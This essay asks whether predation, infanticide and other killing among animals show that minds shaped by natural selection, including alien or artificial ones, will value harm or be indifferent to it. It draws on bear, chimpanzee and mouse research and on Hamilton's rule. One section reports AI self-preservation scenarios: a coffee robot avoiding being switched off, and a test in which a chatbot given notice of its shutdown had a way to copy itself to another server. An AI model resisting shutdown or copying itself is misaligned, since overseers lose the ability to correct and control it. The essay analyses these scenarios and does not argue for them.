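# Cruelty in Nature as Evidence about the Values of Minds Shaped by Selection

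## The argument from cruelty in nature to the values of other minds

Predation, parasitism and the killing of young are common among animals, and biologists explain them by natural selection. Some people treat this harshness as evidence about minds in general. They reason that if selection made animals that kill, then any mind it shapes, including an alien or artificial one, will value domination or at least not care about suffering. They usually make the argument in a sentence or two and seldom write out the steps.

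A typical case is the male brown bear that kills a cub. A female with cubs does not mate, and her cubs stay with her for a year and a half or more. *Litter loss triggers estrus in a nonsocial seasonal breeder* (Steyaert, Swenson and Zedrosser, 2014) reports that bears in Sweden who lost a litter in the mating season began, within a day or two, to roam like females looking for a mate. In 70 of the 77 cases where the mother's fate was known, she came out of her den the next spring with new cubs. Genetic tests in *Mating Strategies in Relation to Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Non‐Social Carnivore* (Bellemain, Swenson and Taberlet, 2006) indicated that the killers had not fathered the dead cubs and that the presumed killers fathered the next litter. Biologists call this sexually selected infanticide. Other bear researchers dispute this interpretation, as Steyaert and colleagues acknowledge,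 but where it is right, a male that kills cubs gains offspring he would not otherwise have had.

Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild grizzlies until one ate him and his girlfriend. Rodriguez-Ortega, in *The Beast Within*, quotes Herzog's verdict that the common denominator of the universe is "chaos, hostility and murder". An interviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *On Treadwell’s turf* asked Herzog about another phrase from the film, the "overwhelming indifference of nature". These are different verdicts, because hostility involves intending harm, while indifference means taking no notice of it.

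Herzog was talking about the universe. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has put the version about minds plainly. Natural selection, writes Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, is "brutally competitive" and tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, most of which would destroy a rival if they could get away with it. In an academic paper with his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich he extends the thought to other planets. Selection is the only natural process known to build complex functioning things, so alien life probably goes back to it, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think it plausible that aliens would share the human hunger for power. (They do not think the same of AI systems whose reproduction people control.)

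### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Nature is full of killing and suffering.
2. Selection for survival and reproduction produced this.
3. What a process selects for shows in what its products value.
4. Other minds under similar selection will value the same things.

People draw one of two conclusions from cruelty in nature. The **strong conclusion** is that minds shaped by selection will want to harm or dominate others. The **weak conclusion** is that they will be indifferent to harm, so another's suffering will not count for or against anything they do. This conclusion is weak because it claims less, but an indifferent mind may still do enormous damage while pursuing something else. It has no reason to seek out victims, though, and anyone who can make harming others a disadvantage to it can change what it does. A mind that wants domination for its own sake will accept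 some disadvantage to get it.

The first two premises are claims about natural history, and the bear is evidence for both. Premise 3 moves from how selection works to what a mind values, and it has two readings. In the male bear, selection might have "selected for" the result, more offspring, or the behaviour that produced it, killing cubs. On the first reading, the bear values having offspring, and nothing follows about harm by another mind unless someone shows that harm would serve that mind's ends too. On the second reading, the bear values killing, which leads almost directly to the strong conclusion but is a much bolder claim about bears.

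The weak conclusion requires only that selection never built any concern for the cub into the male. Even this conclusion faces a difficulty, because selection also shaped the cub's mother. The bear researcher Andreas Zedrosser, writing for general readers in *Sex, intrigues, and murder*, says that mothers will fight anyone who threatens their cubs, and that a female mates with almost every adult male in her vicinity, so that each of them has to treat her next cubs as possibly his own. Applied to the mother, premise 3 implies devotion, at least to her own young. Anyone who defends the argument therefore needs a reason to take the male, rather than the mother, as the guide to other minds.

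Premise 4 depends on the word "similar". A wolf in a forest and a dog in a kennel both come from populations in which some animals bred and others did not, and on the usual definition both are products of selection. Whether this makes them similar enough for the premise depends on what that definition includes.

### What natural selection is

The definition most writers in this debate use comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who set out three conditions in 1970. Boudry and Friederich quote them, and in plainer words they are:

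- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heritability.** Offspring resemble their parents in whatever makes the difference.

Natural selection occurs where all three conditions hold. Lewontin's 1985 restatement dropped the reference to phenotypes (an organism's observable traits) and left three abstract principles. Neither version mentions genes or flesh. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* applies the conditions to the algorithms that recommend videos and posts, since companies keep and refine the ones that hook users and discontinue the rest.

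A small example with invented numbers shows the conditions at work. Take 100 male bears, of which 10 have a tendency to kill cubs they did not father. Suppose that a killer leaves 1.2 adult sons on average and any other male leaves 1.0, and that sons always take after their fathers. In the next generation there are 12 killers and 90 others, so the killers' share has gone from 10% to about 11.8%. In general, if *p* is the share of killers now, their share one generation later is

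1.2*p* / (1.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*)).

Repeat the step and killers become the majority in the thirteenth generation. By the twentieth they make up about 81% of the males. (The forest need not fill up with bears. If food limits the total and starvation takes both kinds equally, the shares come out the same.)

Killing does not spread if any one of these conditions is missing. If every male is a killer from the start, there is no variation, so nothing can spread. If killers also leave 1.0 sons, their share stays at 10%. If sons do not take after their fathers, and a tenth of them become killers whoever their fathers are, the share stays at 10% however many sons the killers have.

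The formula contains no term for what a bear wants. Replacing "tends to kill cubs" with "tends to run away" while keeping the 1.2 would not change the arithmetic. A trait spreads because of how many copies its carriers leave, so the calculation also works for a trait with no psychology behind it, such as thicker fur.

### Fitness, motive, preference and moral value

The 1.2 in the example is a **fitness**, the expected number of descendants, or of gene copies, that a variant leaves. Because this is an expectation, a male of a very fit variant may still drown before he breeds. Fitness is a measure that biologists use, and bears need not have it as a goal.

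A **motive** is the internal state that drives behaviour, such as hunger, fear or attachment. People, including experts, often confuse motive with fitness. In July 2026 a webcam in Katmai National Park in Alaska showed a female bear killing and eating another female's cub. In Popular Science's *Mother brown bear kills cub on Katmai Bear Cam*, the naturalist Mike Fitz compares the event with infanticide by males. He explains that a male who kills cubs wants to mate with their mother, and kills "so that that male bear can pass its own genes along". The wish to mate is a motive, while passing on genes is the effect that made the behaviour spread, and the bear may be unaware of it. Zedrosser says nobody knows how a male tells his own cubs from a stranger's. He may remember the females he mated with, or the cubs may smell familiar, but neither mechanism requires him to want descendants.

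The Katmai female shows how little we can infer from the act alone. No male was involved, so Fitz ruled out the mating explanation. His colleagues doubted that she was hungry, because the river was full of salmon, and wondered whether the cub had triggered a predatory response by running. That spring she had also adopted a cub that another bear had abandoned.

A **preference** is a stable ranking of outcomes that guides an agent's choices, whereas a motive can come and go within the hour. Steyaert, Reusch and colleagues (2013), in *Infanticide as a male reproductive strategy has a nutritive risk effect*, found that mothers with new cubs ate a poorer diet in the mating season than females without cubs, apparently because they were avoiding males, and that the gap reversed after the season. If a mother gives up better food to protect her cubs whenever the two conflict, it is reasonable to credit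 her with a preference for living cubs over good food, though the diet data alone cannot show what goes on in her head.

**Moral value** is what is good or worth wanting, regardless of what anyone wants or what happens to spread. Boudry retells a scene from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that shows the difference between moral value and preference. A restaurant serves an animal bred to want to be eaten, which comes to the table and recommends cuts of itself. One diner, Arthur Dent, finds this heartless. His friends ask whether he would rather eat an animal that does not want to be eaten. Everyone at the table knows what the animal wants, but they still disagree about whether eating it is all right.

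### Three senses of "a mind optimising for survival"

The phrases "optimised for survival" and "optimising for survival" have at least three meanings. They can describe a mind that selection for survival produced, one that wants survival for its own sake, or one that seeks survival as a means to something else. Versions of the argument often treat these meanings as one, but none entails another. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute each claim of entailment.

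A newborn bear cub suckles because it is hungry. Selection for survival produced the cub and its appetite, since cubs that did not suckle died. But the cub has no idea of its own survival, so it cannot want survival for its own sake or work out that staying alive would help it get something else it wants.

Suppose an engineer writes, in one go, a program whose only final goal is to keep itself running. It had no ancestors or rivals, so selection did not produce it. It wants nothing else, so it wants survival for its own sake.

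*Seeking survival as a means.* A robot that can plan and has the job of fetching coffee may avoid being switched off before it finishes. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the reason: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". This could happen even though engineers designed the robot and selection for survival played no part. The robot would seek survival only as a means to getting the coffee delivered, so if a second robot were certain to bring the coffee, the first would have no reason to avoid being switched off.

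Premise 2 concerns only the first of these senses. Concluding that a mind *wants* to survive requires premise 3, and a writer who moves from "optimised for survival" to "bent on survival" has relied on that premise without defending it. Wanting to survive also does not imply wanting to harm anybody. The coffee robot, for example, is a danger only to people who block its way to the kitchen.

### Sutskever and LeCun on machines

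Two well-known AI researchers have applied this reasoning to machines and reached opposite conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a short film that The Guardian released in November 2023, based on conversations from 2016 to 2019. The film describes AGI as a computer system that can do any task a human can, only better. Sutskever said that the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs would matter enormously and that people had to program them correctly. Otherwise, he said, natural selection would favour systems that "prioritise their own survival above all else".

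The remark is conditional, since correct programming would avert the outcome. It also reaches only the weak conclusion, not the strong one, because Sutskever went on to say that he did not expect such systems to hate humans. He compared their treatment of humans to the way people treat animals. People are fond of animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. Hendrycks (2023) has since argued the evolutionary case at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

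Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had taken the other side in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence is a means to a goal, not a source of goals, and that it no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, whereas AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They also doubted that intelligence and dominance go together in animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. If that is right, it also weakens the strong conclusion for evolved minds, since a single intelligent species includes both cooperative members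 and members that seek dominance.

LeCun and Zador share some ground with Sutskever, since they accept something close to premise 3 for animals. They say that survival and propagation became goals, held as instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. They object to applying premise 4 to machines, which in their view have undergone no similar selection. Sutskever infers a priority on survival from the presence of selection, while LeCun and Zador infer from its absence that machines have no such instinct. The suckling cub is a counterexample to the first inference, and the self-preserving program is a counterexample to the second. LeCun and Zador can fairly reply that somebody would have to write that program, and that a goal is unlikely to appear unless someone puts it there.

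Their reply does not cover the coffee robot. A system may seek survival as a means to another goal whatever its history, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has moved between the two kinds of wanting in his public remarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he was discussing a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email with notice of its imminent shutdown and details of how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's writer asked him whether the chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, had a survival instinct, he described survival as a means, answering that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive. On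 that account, a system might resist a shutdown that got in the way of its task even if an engineer could prove that it had never been selected for survival.

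## Harm, suffering and cruelty among animals

The first premise is that nature is full of killing and suffering, and people who use the argument often speak of "cruelty" too. Killing, suffering and cruelty need different kinds of evidence. A trail camera can record a killing, but to say that the victim suffered, we have to know something about what it can feel, and to call the killer cruel, we have to know something about what the killer wanted.

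| Term | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to another's body, survival or chance of breeding | Seeing the damage |
| Aggression | Attacking or threatening another animal | Seeing the attack or the threat |
| Predation | Killing another animal for food | Seeing the kill and the meal |
| Suffering | Experience that feels bad to the one who has it | Reason to think that the victim can feel, and that this feels bad to it |
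| Indifference | Giving another's suffering no weight, for or against | The attacker behaves the same way whether or not the victim suffers |
| Cruelty | Causing suffering because one wants or enjoys the suffering itself | The attacker prefers a victim that suffers to one that does not, when nothing else differs |

The psychologist Victor Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, defines cruelty somewhat more broadly, as deliberately inflicting pain on a living creature, "sometimes indifferently, but often with delight". By this definition, a bored torturer who only wants a confession is cruel, which matches ordinary speech. But the strong conclusion is about minds that want to harm others, so the narrower sense, in which the suffering is the goal, matters more for it. Nell also requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, because a creature without one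 cannot intend to cause pain.

### Wasps, cats, hyenas and chimpanzees

Many species of wasp lay their eggs inside living caterpillars. The larvae hatch and eat the caterpillar from within, and it often stays alive until they have nearly finished. Darwin found such wasps hard to reconcile with a benevolent creator. The larvae harm the caterpillar, but whether it suffers depends on whether caterpillars can feel anything. We can rule out cruelty, because nothing suggests that a wasp larva has any idea that its food might be in pain. For the same reason, the larva is indifferent only in the sense that it lacks concern for the caterpillar, not in the sense that it knowingly disregards pain.

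When a cat repeatedly catches a mouse and lets it go, the mouse is a mammal in apparent distress, so it is easy to accept that it suffers. The cat's behavior looks like torture, but an attraction to small things that move suddenly is a simpler explanation than a taste for fear. Cats do much the same to a toy mouse on a string, which feels nothing, and WikiVet, an online veterinary reference, lists smell, size and movement among the triggers for a cat's hunting.

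A fox that gets into a henhouse may kill every bird and carry off one. Biologists call this surplus killing, and spotted hyenas sometimes do it too. It shows that the killer does not stop when it has enough to eat, but little else. Wild prey usually scatter after the first kill, but hens in a henhouse cannot, so a fox that bites any bird that flutters may keep biting until all the birds are still.

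Nell quotes the zoologist Hans Kruuk's account of an ordinary hyena kill in the Serengeti, in which four spotted hyenas ran down a wildebeest and bit at its loins and testicles. The wildebeest fell eight minutes after it had stopped running, and died two minutes later while the hyenas pulled out its insides. If it had died at once, the hyenas would have had the same meal and faced less risk from its horns. They seem indifferent to the suffering, since they gain nothing from it and don't try to shorten it. Lions can also kill slowly, since they strangle their prey, which can take an hour with an adult wildebeest.

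Chimpanzee raids are the hardest of these cases. Males travel together into a neighbouring community's territory and attack the chimpanzees they find there. Chimpanzees are clever, so the attackers may know their victim is in pain, a possibility we can dismiss for a larva. According to Nell, their excitement during these attacks appears indistinguishable from their excitement when they hunt monkeys. This is evidence that chimpanzees find attacking thrilling, but we cannot tell from it whether the thrill comes from the victim's pain, the fight or being in a gang.

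### How often animals kill their own species

Researchers have counted infanticide by males, as seen in brown bears, more carefully than any other form of killing within species. Lukas and Huchard (2014), in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, gathered field records on 260 mammal species and found infanticide by males in 119 (46%). They classed a species as infanticidal only if observers in the wild had unambiguously identified an adult male as the killer, and as free of infanticide only if researchers had watched its females and young for more than three breeding seasons.

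This is a count of species, so a species whose males rarely kill infants counts the same as one whose males are the main cause of infant death. The sample is also not typical of mammals, because 90 of the 260 species are primates. GMA News reported a lower estimate from Huchard, about 25%, for mammals as a whole.

The killing is also very uneven. Lukas and Huchard found it in 66% of the species that live in stable groups of both sexes, 40% of solitary species, 23% of species with female-only groups and 18% of species that live in pairs. The breeding calendar makes a large difference as well. Males kill infants in 28% of the species whose females give birth about once a year and in 76% of the others. Where a female cannot conceive again until next year in any case, a male gains no earlier chance to mate by killing her young. (Species that breed in one season but not every year, like the brown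 bear, are an exception, and Lukas and Huchard left them out of the annual group.)

This pattern is hard to explain if the killings are accidents or the acts of disturbed animals, because accidents would not follow the breeding calendar. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy proposed in the 1970s that infanticide could be an evolved reproductive strategy, and she told Smithsonian Magazine that this can be true of males "and sometimes females as well". Lukas and Huchard reconstructed the order in which infanticide, group living and pairing evolved, and found no support for the idea that the threat of infanticide drove females to live in groups or to pair with a male who would guard their young. Infanticide tended to appear after a species had begun to live in groups. It also tended to disappear in lineages whose males have large testes, a sign that females mate with many males, as female brown bears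 do.

Females also kill infants of their own species. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a later count by Lukas and Huchard, who found infanticide by females in 89 of 289 mammal species and thought the killers were mostly removing competitors of their own young. The balance between the sexes depends partly on what researchers call infanticide. In the primate literature that *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* reviews, reports that use the word identify males as the killers far more often than females. Adding fatal abuse, neglect and kidnapping brings the numbers to 131 males and 137 females. This broader total measures harm better than aggression, because it includes deaths from neglect, in which the mother did not attack her infant.

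Animals sometimes raise a rival's offspring instead of killing them. Beissinger and Berg (2024), in *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, studied a small parrot species in Venezuela and found that stepparents adopted the young of a dead bird as often as they killed them. Males who adopted later nested with the widow and began breeding younger than their competitors, so a male can get a mate by raising chicks as well as by killing them.

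The best-known records of adults being killed come from chimpanzees. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested whether killers gain food or mates by removing rivals, or whether people caused the violence by destroying habitat or feeding the animals. They pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities, which contained 152 killings. Observers saw 58 of these, so most of the total rests on indirect evidence.

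Killing rates did not vary with the measures of human impact that Wilson and colleagues used. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* notes that the rates did rise with the number of males in a community and with population density. This favours the first explanation without proving it. Researchers who work with chimpanzees living alongside people disagreed with the conclusion in an article on ProSocial World, pointing out that habitat destruction, crop raiding and poaching have a long history that is particular to each place. If they are right, a general measure of human impact could miss the local conditions that affected killing.

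Chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda have since provided a case of violence that is hard to blame on people feeding them. Their community of about 200 began to divide in 2015 and was two separate groups by 2018. According to SciTechDaily's *Largest Known Wild Chimpanzee Community Breaks Apart After Decades of Unity* (2026), nobody had given these chimpanzees food, and researchers saw or strongly inferred 7 attacks on adult males and 17 on infants between 2018 and 2024. Down To Earth's *When bonds break* reports that one group had 10 mature males and the other about 30. The smaller group carried out the attacks. This fits poorly with the view that chimpanzees kill when they can do so at little risk to themselves, though a small group can still send out a party that outnumbers whomever it meets.

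Population density does not fully explain killing among chimpanzees at other sites either. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that killings at Taï in Ivory Coast stayed rare even when the population was denser than it is now. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and there is very little evidence that they kill one another, although *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes one case. They can still be aggressive. In a comparison of captive groups, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* found two bonobo groups among the three most aggressive and another two among the three least aggressive.

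Everyday aggression is a poor guide to killing among primates. *Origins of violence* found infanticide in 65% of the primate species it compared, killing of adults between groups in 22% and killing of adults within groups in 19%. The three kinds of killing tended to evolve together, but they were only weakly linked to milder aggression, so a species whose members often fight may seldom kill. Selection can favour killing under some conditions and tolerance under others, and both outcomes are common enough that a person could choose examples to make nature look either savage or peaceful.

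### Whether any animal wants the harm itself

An animal might kill because it wants food, the hunt or the victim's pain. *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat* (Adamec, 1976) separates the first motive from the other two. Adamec kept six cats without food for 48 hours and determined which of six foods, including tinned fish, salmon and freshly killed rat, each preferred. He then let a cat eat for 45 seconds before introducing a live rat about four feet away. Each time, the cat stopped eating and went for the rat. According to WikiVet, the cats carried the dead rat back towards the food, then returned to their meal with almost no interest in eating the rat.

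The cats' behaviour suggests that they have a motive to hunt that does not switch off when food is available. A cat that wanted as much food as possible might also kill first and eat afterwards, because the rat could escape and the salmon could not, but such a cat should have shown more interest in the rat. Hunger still matters. Pictures of Cats' *Domestic cat predatory behaviour linked to hunger, prey size and personality* summarises a 1979 experiment which found that hungry cats were more likely to kill. Neither result shows whether a cat cares what the rat feels.

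Experiments on mice come closer to testing whether animals enjoy attacking, and they show that some mice find a fight rewarding in itself. *Habenula as a Neural Substrate for Aggressive Behavior* describes a 2016 experiment by Golden and colleagues that used a method called conditioned place preference. A mouse has an experience in one chamber, and the researchers later see whether it seeks out or avoids that chamber. Aggressive mice came to prefer the chamber where they had fought, while non-aggressive mice came to avoid it. The researchers then used light to control nerve fibres running to the lateral habenula, a small brain region that is active when something bad happens or an expected reward fails to arrive. Stimulating the fibres reduced the habenula's activity and made mice prefer the chamber, while inhibiting them did the opposite.

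*The lateral habenula as a master regulator* distinguishes reactive aggression, which is unpleasant for the attacker, from appetitive aggression, which is rewarding. A mouse that lashes out when cornered shows the first kind, and one that goes looking for a fight shows the second. A region in the hypothalamus plays a part in appetitive aggression, and *Aggression Unleashed* describes it as a regulator of "aggression-seeking", meaning what an animal does to get the chance to attack. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing this region stops males from attacking each other, and activating it makes them attack females and even inanimate objects.

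The attacks on objects matter here, because an object cannot suffer. They show that the machinery of attack can run without a victim in pain, though a mouse whose brain somebody is controlling with light is not in a normal state. A mouse that enjoys a natural fight may enjoy winning, or the effort, or driving a rival away. To show that it wanted the rival's pain, researchers would have to vary the pain and keep the rest of the fight the same, and none of these experiments does that. (Whether a mouse kills pups or looks after them can also change with its circumstances, so a mouse that attacks today need not have a lasting wish to do harm.)

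Nell's theory of how pain itself could become rewarding starts with how difficult hunting is. On Isle Royale in Lake Superior, wolves killed a moose in only 6 of 131 observed hunts, so an animal that enjoyed nothing until the meal would have little motivation to keep hunting. Nell therefore thinks that the hunt must be rewarding too, and he cites brain stimulation experiments as evidence. Animals will work to receive a current at brain sites that trigger a quiet, stalking attack, whereas most soon learn to turn off a current that triggers rage.

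Whenever a predator kills for food, the prey struggles, cries out and bleeds. Nell argues that predators come to find these signs rewarding in themselves, as animals generally do with signals that regularly come before food. He calls the signs the "pain-blood-death complex". In his account, human ancestors inherited this reward when they took up hunting. With *Homo erectus*, about 1.5 million years ago, they became able to intend to cause pain, and began using cruelty to gain and keep power.

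Nell's theory therefore does not make wild animals cruel. He explicitly limits cruelty to hominids, by which he means humans and their extinct relatives. He says a hyena is attracted to the signs of pain, which it could be without any idea that the zebra feels something, a little like a dog that gets excited at the sound of a tin opener. If screams stopped coming before meals, we would expect the attraction to fade, whereas an animal that wanted the suffering itself would keep seeking it.

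Several psychologists objected to Nell's theory when it appeared. Schuster (2006), in *Nice idea, but is it science?*, complained that Nell had proposed no research programme to show that cruelty is rewarding in itself, apart from any advantage it brings. That is a serious gap, because the brain evidence is about hunting, which everyone agrees is advantageous. Ainslie (2006), in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, wanted to separate the euphoria of hunting or battle from the enjoyment of a victim's suffering. If they are separate, Nell's theory explains hunters' excitement but leaves sadism unexplained.

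Evidence from humans also poses a problem for Nell's account. *A murky portrait of human cruelty* (2006) cites research in which expressions of pain usually inhibit cruel behaviour. That would be odd if humans had inherited from predators a tendency to find a victim's cries rewarding. Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon (2006), in *Considering the roles of affect and culture*, add that hostile aggression is not inherently rewarding, though people may enjoy it when their culture gives it a meaning. Humans are the only species that clearly contains cruel individuals, and even in humans cruelty does not look like a simple inheritance from hunting.

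### How much wild animals suffer

Premise 1 requires that there be a lot of suffering in nature, and hardly anyone who thinks animals can feel would deny that there is. Some writers go further and claim that suffering outweighs enjoyment. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave an early academic defence of this claim in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). He defines an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering over a period, so a brief agony counts for less than a long one of the same intensity.

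To estimate the total suffering among animals, we must first decide which animals to count. Behaviour can mislead us about what an animal feels. A goose will carefully roll a stray egg back to her nest, but she will do the same with a beer bottle, and if somebody removes the egg halfway, she continues the rolling motion. Even a person with a severed spine may pull a leg away from a flame without feeling pain. Ng proposed counting species whose behaviour is "plastic", meaning that they choose between responses that their genes have not fixed in advance. He thought that birds and mammals probably qualify and that lower vertebrates and invertebrates are debatable. This criterion is an assumption about consciousness, not a way of detecting it, and Ng himself says that the ability to learn does not guarantee consciousness, because a chess computer can learn. *The Role of Emotional Suffering in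 the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025) notes that scientific interest in animal emotions has grown steadily in recent decades, but any total still depends enormously on which animals we count.

Ng's main argument rests on how many animals die before they breed. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood. If the number of bullfrogs stays roughly the same, each female leaves on average about one daughter that survives to breed, and almost all the rest of her young starve or are eaten. Ng finds it hard to imagine that their lives are good on balance. An animal that finds food and mates probably does have a good life, but for every one that succeeds, dozens or thousands fail.

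The argument is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Many of those thousands die as eggs, perhaps before they can feel anything, and an animal that dies within minutes has little time to suffer. An animal that fails to breed is not necessarily miserable either. Michelle Graham of the Wild Animal Initiative, responding to a talk by Groff on the subject, pointed out that most ants never reproduce, and it would be odd to conclude from this alone that they are miserable.

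Ng also offered a mathematical argument. Suppose that *n* animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds, that success brings enjoyment and that failure brings suffering. Both feelings cost the body something, such as energy. Let *f*(*c*) be the amount of feeling that a cost *c* produces, with the same function for enjoyment and suffering, and with diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of cost adds less feeling. In the model, selection favours the largest total of enjoyment in success and suffering in failure that a fixed average cost allows, because a bigger contrast gives a stronger incentive. Call the cost of suffering *c*ₛ and the cost of enjoyment *c*ₑ. The best split satisfies

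*f*′(*c*ₛ) = *n* × *f*′(*c*ₑ),

where *f*′ is the feeling that one more unit of cost would add. When *n* is greater than 1, *c*ₛ comes out smaller than *c*ₑ. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than a successful one enjoys, but there are *n* of them. Ng concluded that total suffering, *n* × *f*(*c*ₛ), must exceed total enjoyment, *f*(*c*ₑ), and he called this the Buddhist Premise.

It does not follow, as Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed. If we use the equation above to replace *n*, suffering exceeds enjoyment only when

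*f*(*c*ₛ) × *f*′(*c*ₛ) > *f*(*c*ₑ) × *f*′(*c*ₑ).

Each side is half the slope of *f*². Since *c*ₛ is the smaller cost, Ng's conclusion is guaranteed if *f*² has diminishing returns, which is a stronger condition than diminishing returns in *f*.

The balance between suffering and enjoyment depends heavily on how feeling grows with the resources used to produce it. With 100 failures for every success, total suffering is 10 times total enjoyment if feeling grows with the cube root of those resources. The two are equal if it grows with the square root, and enjoyment is 100 times suffering if it grows with the two-thirds power. All three functions have diminishing returns, and nobody knows whether any of them describes a real animal.

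Unlike the simple argument, the model also accounts for the burden that suffering places on an animal. When failure is almost certain, nearly every animal bears that burden, so intense suffering becomes more burdensome overall. Groff compares a species in which 50 of every 100 young die soon after birth with one in which 99 do. In the model, each of the 99 suffers less than each of the 50. More deaths can therefore make the balance better or worse. But nobody has measured the burdens in the model, and Groff does not claim that the result shows wild lives are good. The correction does not change Ng's simple argument about early death.

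One argument that many wild lives are good starts from Ng's own definition, under which all of an animal's time counts. A bird that survives to adulthood may spend years feeding, resting and raising young before a bad death that lasts a few minutes. The research may also be biased, since a review quoted by Rethink Priorities says that animal welfare research has concentrated on negative experiences at the expense of positive ones. But Ng thinks that animals feel neutral most of the time because strong feelings use up resources, and if so, those years may contain less enjoyment than they seem to. Also, in most species, only a small minority of the animals born become long-lived adults.

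Better measurements would help but might not end the disagreement. Brian Tomasik, who has written influential essays on wild-animal suffering, replied to Groff on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had never put much weight on Ng's mathematics. He prefers to watch videos of wild animals, read about their lives and make a subjective judgement, although he admits that this invites people to read human feelings into animals. He thinks suffering obviously dominates, because no amount of pleasure in other animals can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering. Someone who holds this moral view could accept every fact about the bird's pleasant years and still think nature is bad on balance.

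## When natural selection favours harming others and when it favours helping

Premise 2, that selection produced the killing in nature, is probably right about much of it, including the male bear's. But selection also produced the mother who fights him, so we need to know why it favours harming in one case and helping in the other. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964 that covers both.

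### Hamilton's rule

A gene that influences how an animal treats others can gain or lose copies in two ways. It can do so through the animal itself, or through any other animal affected that happens to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule adds the two together. An act spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the act costs the actor in fitness, *b* is its effect on the other's fitness, and *r* is their **relatedness**, which is how much likelier they are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random from the population. Relatedness is 1 for identical twins, 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings, 0.125 for first cousins and about 0 for strangers in a large population.

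The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would give up his life for two siblings or eight cousins. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) calculates that saving two siblings, who each count for half a life, exactly offsets the loss of the rescuer's own life, and that saving a cousin as well produces a net gain.

Sinervo also describes an experiment by David Pfennig on tiger salamanders, whose larvae sometimes eat each other. Pfennig raised larvae in tubs with full siblings, half-siblings or strangers. Cannibalism was rarest among full siblings, more common among half-siblings and much more common among strangers. The larvae may recognise kin by smell, since those that hatch and feed together pick up the same odours. *Mating status and kin recognition influence the strength of cannibalism* reports that breeding females of the confused flour beetle likewise preferred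 eating unrelated eggs to related ones, and that both sexes ate fewer eggs once they had begun to reproduce.

The same rule shows when selfish harm spreads. Take an act that gains the actor 3 and costs the victim 5. A gain is a negative cost, so *c* is −3 and *b* is −5, and the rule becomes

−5*r* > −3, or *r* < 0.6.

The act therefore spreads between full siblings as well as between strangers, although it leaves the pair 2 worse off in total. Because full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, selection can favour harming a sibling as long as the victim loses less than twice what the actor gains. In some eagles, for example, the elder chick regularly pecks the younger one to death.

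When the actor and victim are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the victim's loss drops out of the sum. The act then spreads if it benefits the actor, however much the victim loses. This is roughly the case for a male bear and a cub he did not father. It is the best support biology gives to the weak conclusion, indifference to harm, though the zero weight on the cub's loss describes which genes spread, not what the bear wants.

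### Spite

A selfish act harms the victim but benefits the actor, whereas **spite**, in biology, lowers the fitness of both. Spite can satisfy Hamilton's rule only if relatedness is negative, meaning that the actor and victim are less likely to share the gene for the behaviour than two random members of the population.

In a small population this is the normal state of affairs. Relatedness compares individuals with the population average, so an animal's relatedness to all *N* members of its population, itself included, must average zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1. The other *N* − 1 members must therefore add up to −1, which makes the average relatedness to another member

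*r* = −1 / (*N* − 1).

Suppose an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 20, so *b* is −20. In a population of 11, *r* is −0.1 and *rb* is 2, which is more than the actor's loss of 1, so the act spreads. In a population of 101, *r* is −0.01 and *rb* is 0.2, so the act dies out. *rb* equals the actor's loss in a population of 21.

This may be easier to understand in terms of averages than relatedness. A variant spreads if its carriers do better than average, even if they do worse than before. In the population of 11, the act destroys 21 units of fitness, which lowers the average by about 1.9. The actor loses only 1, so it ends up above average. In the population of 101, the average falls by only about 0.2, so the actor, which still loses 1, ends up below average. Even in the small population, the nine bystanders do better than the actor, because they gain the same advantage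 over the victim but lose no fitness themselves.

These conditions are hard to meet. The competitors have to be few, and they have to compete with each other rather than with a wider population. An animal also has to do many times as much damage as it suffers, and attacking another animal is usually risky.

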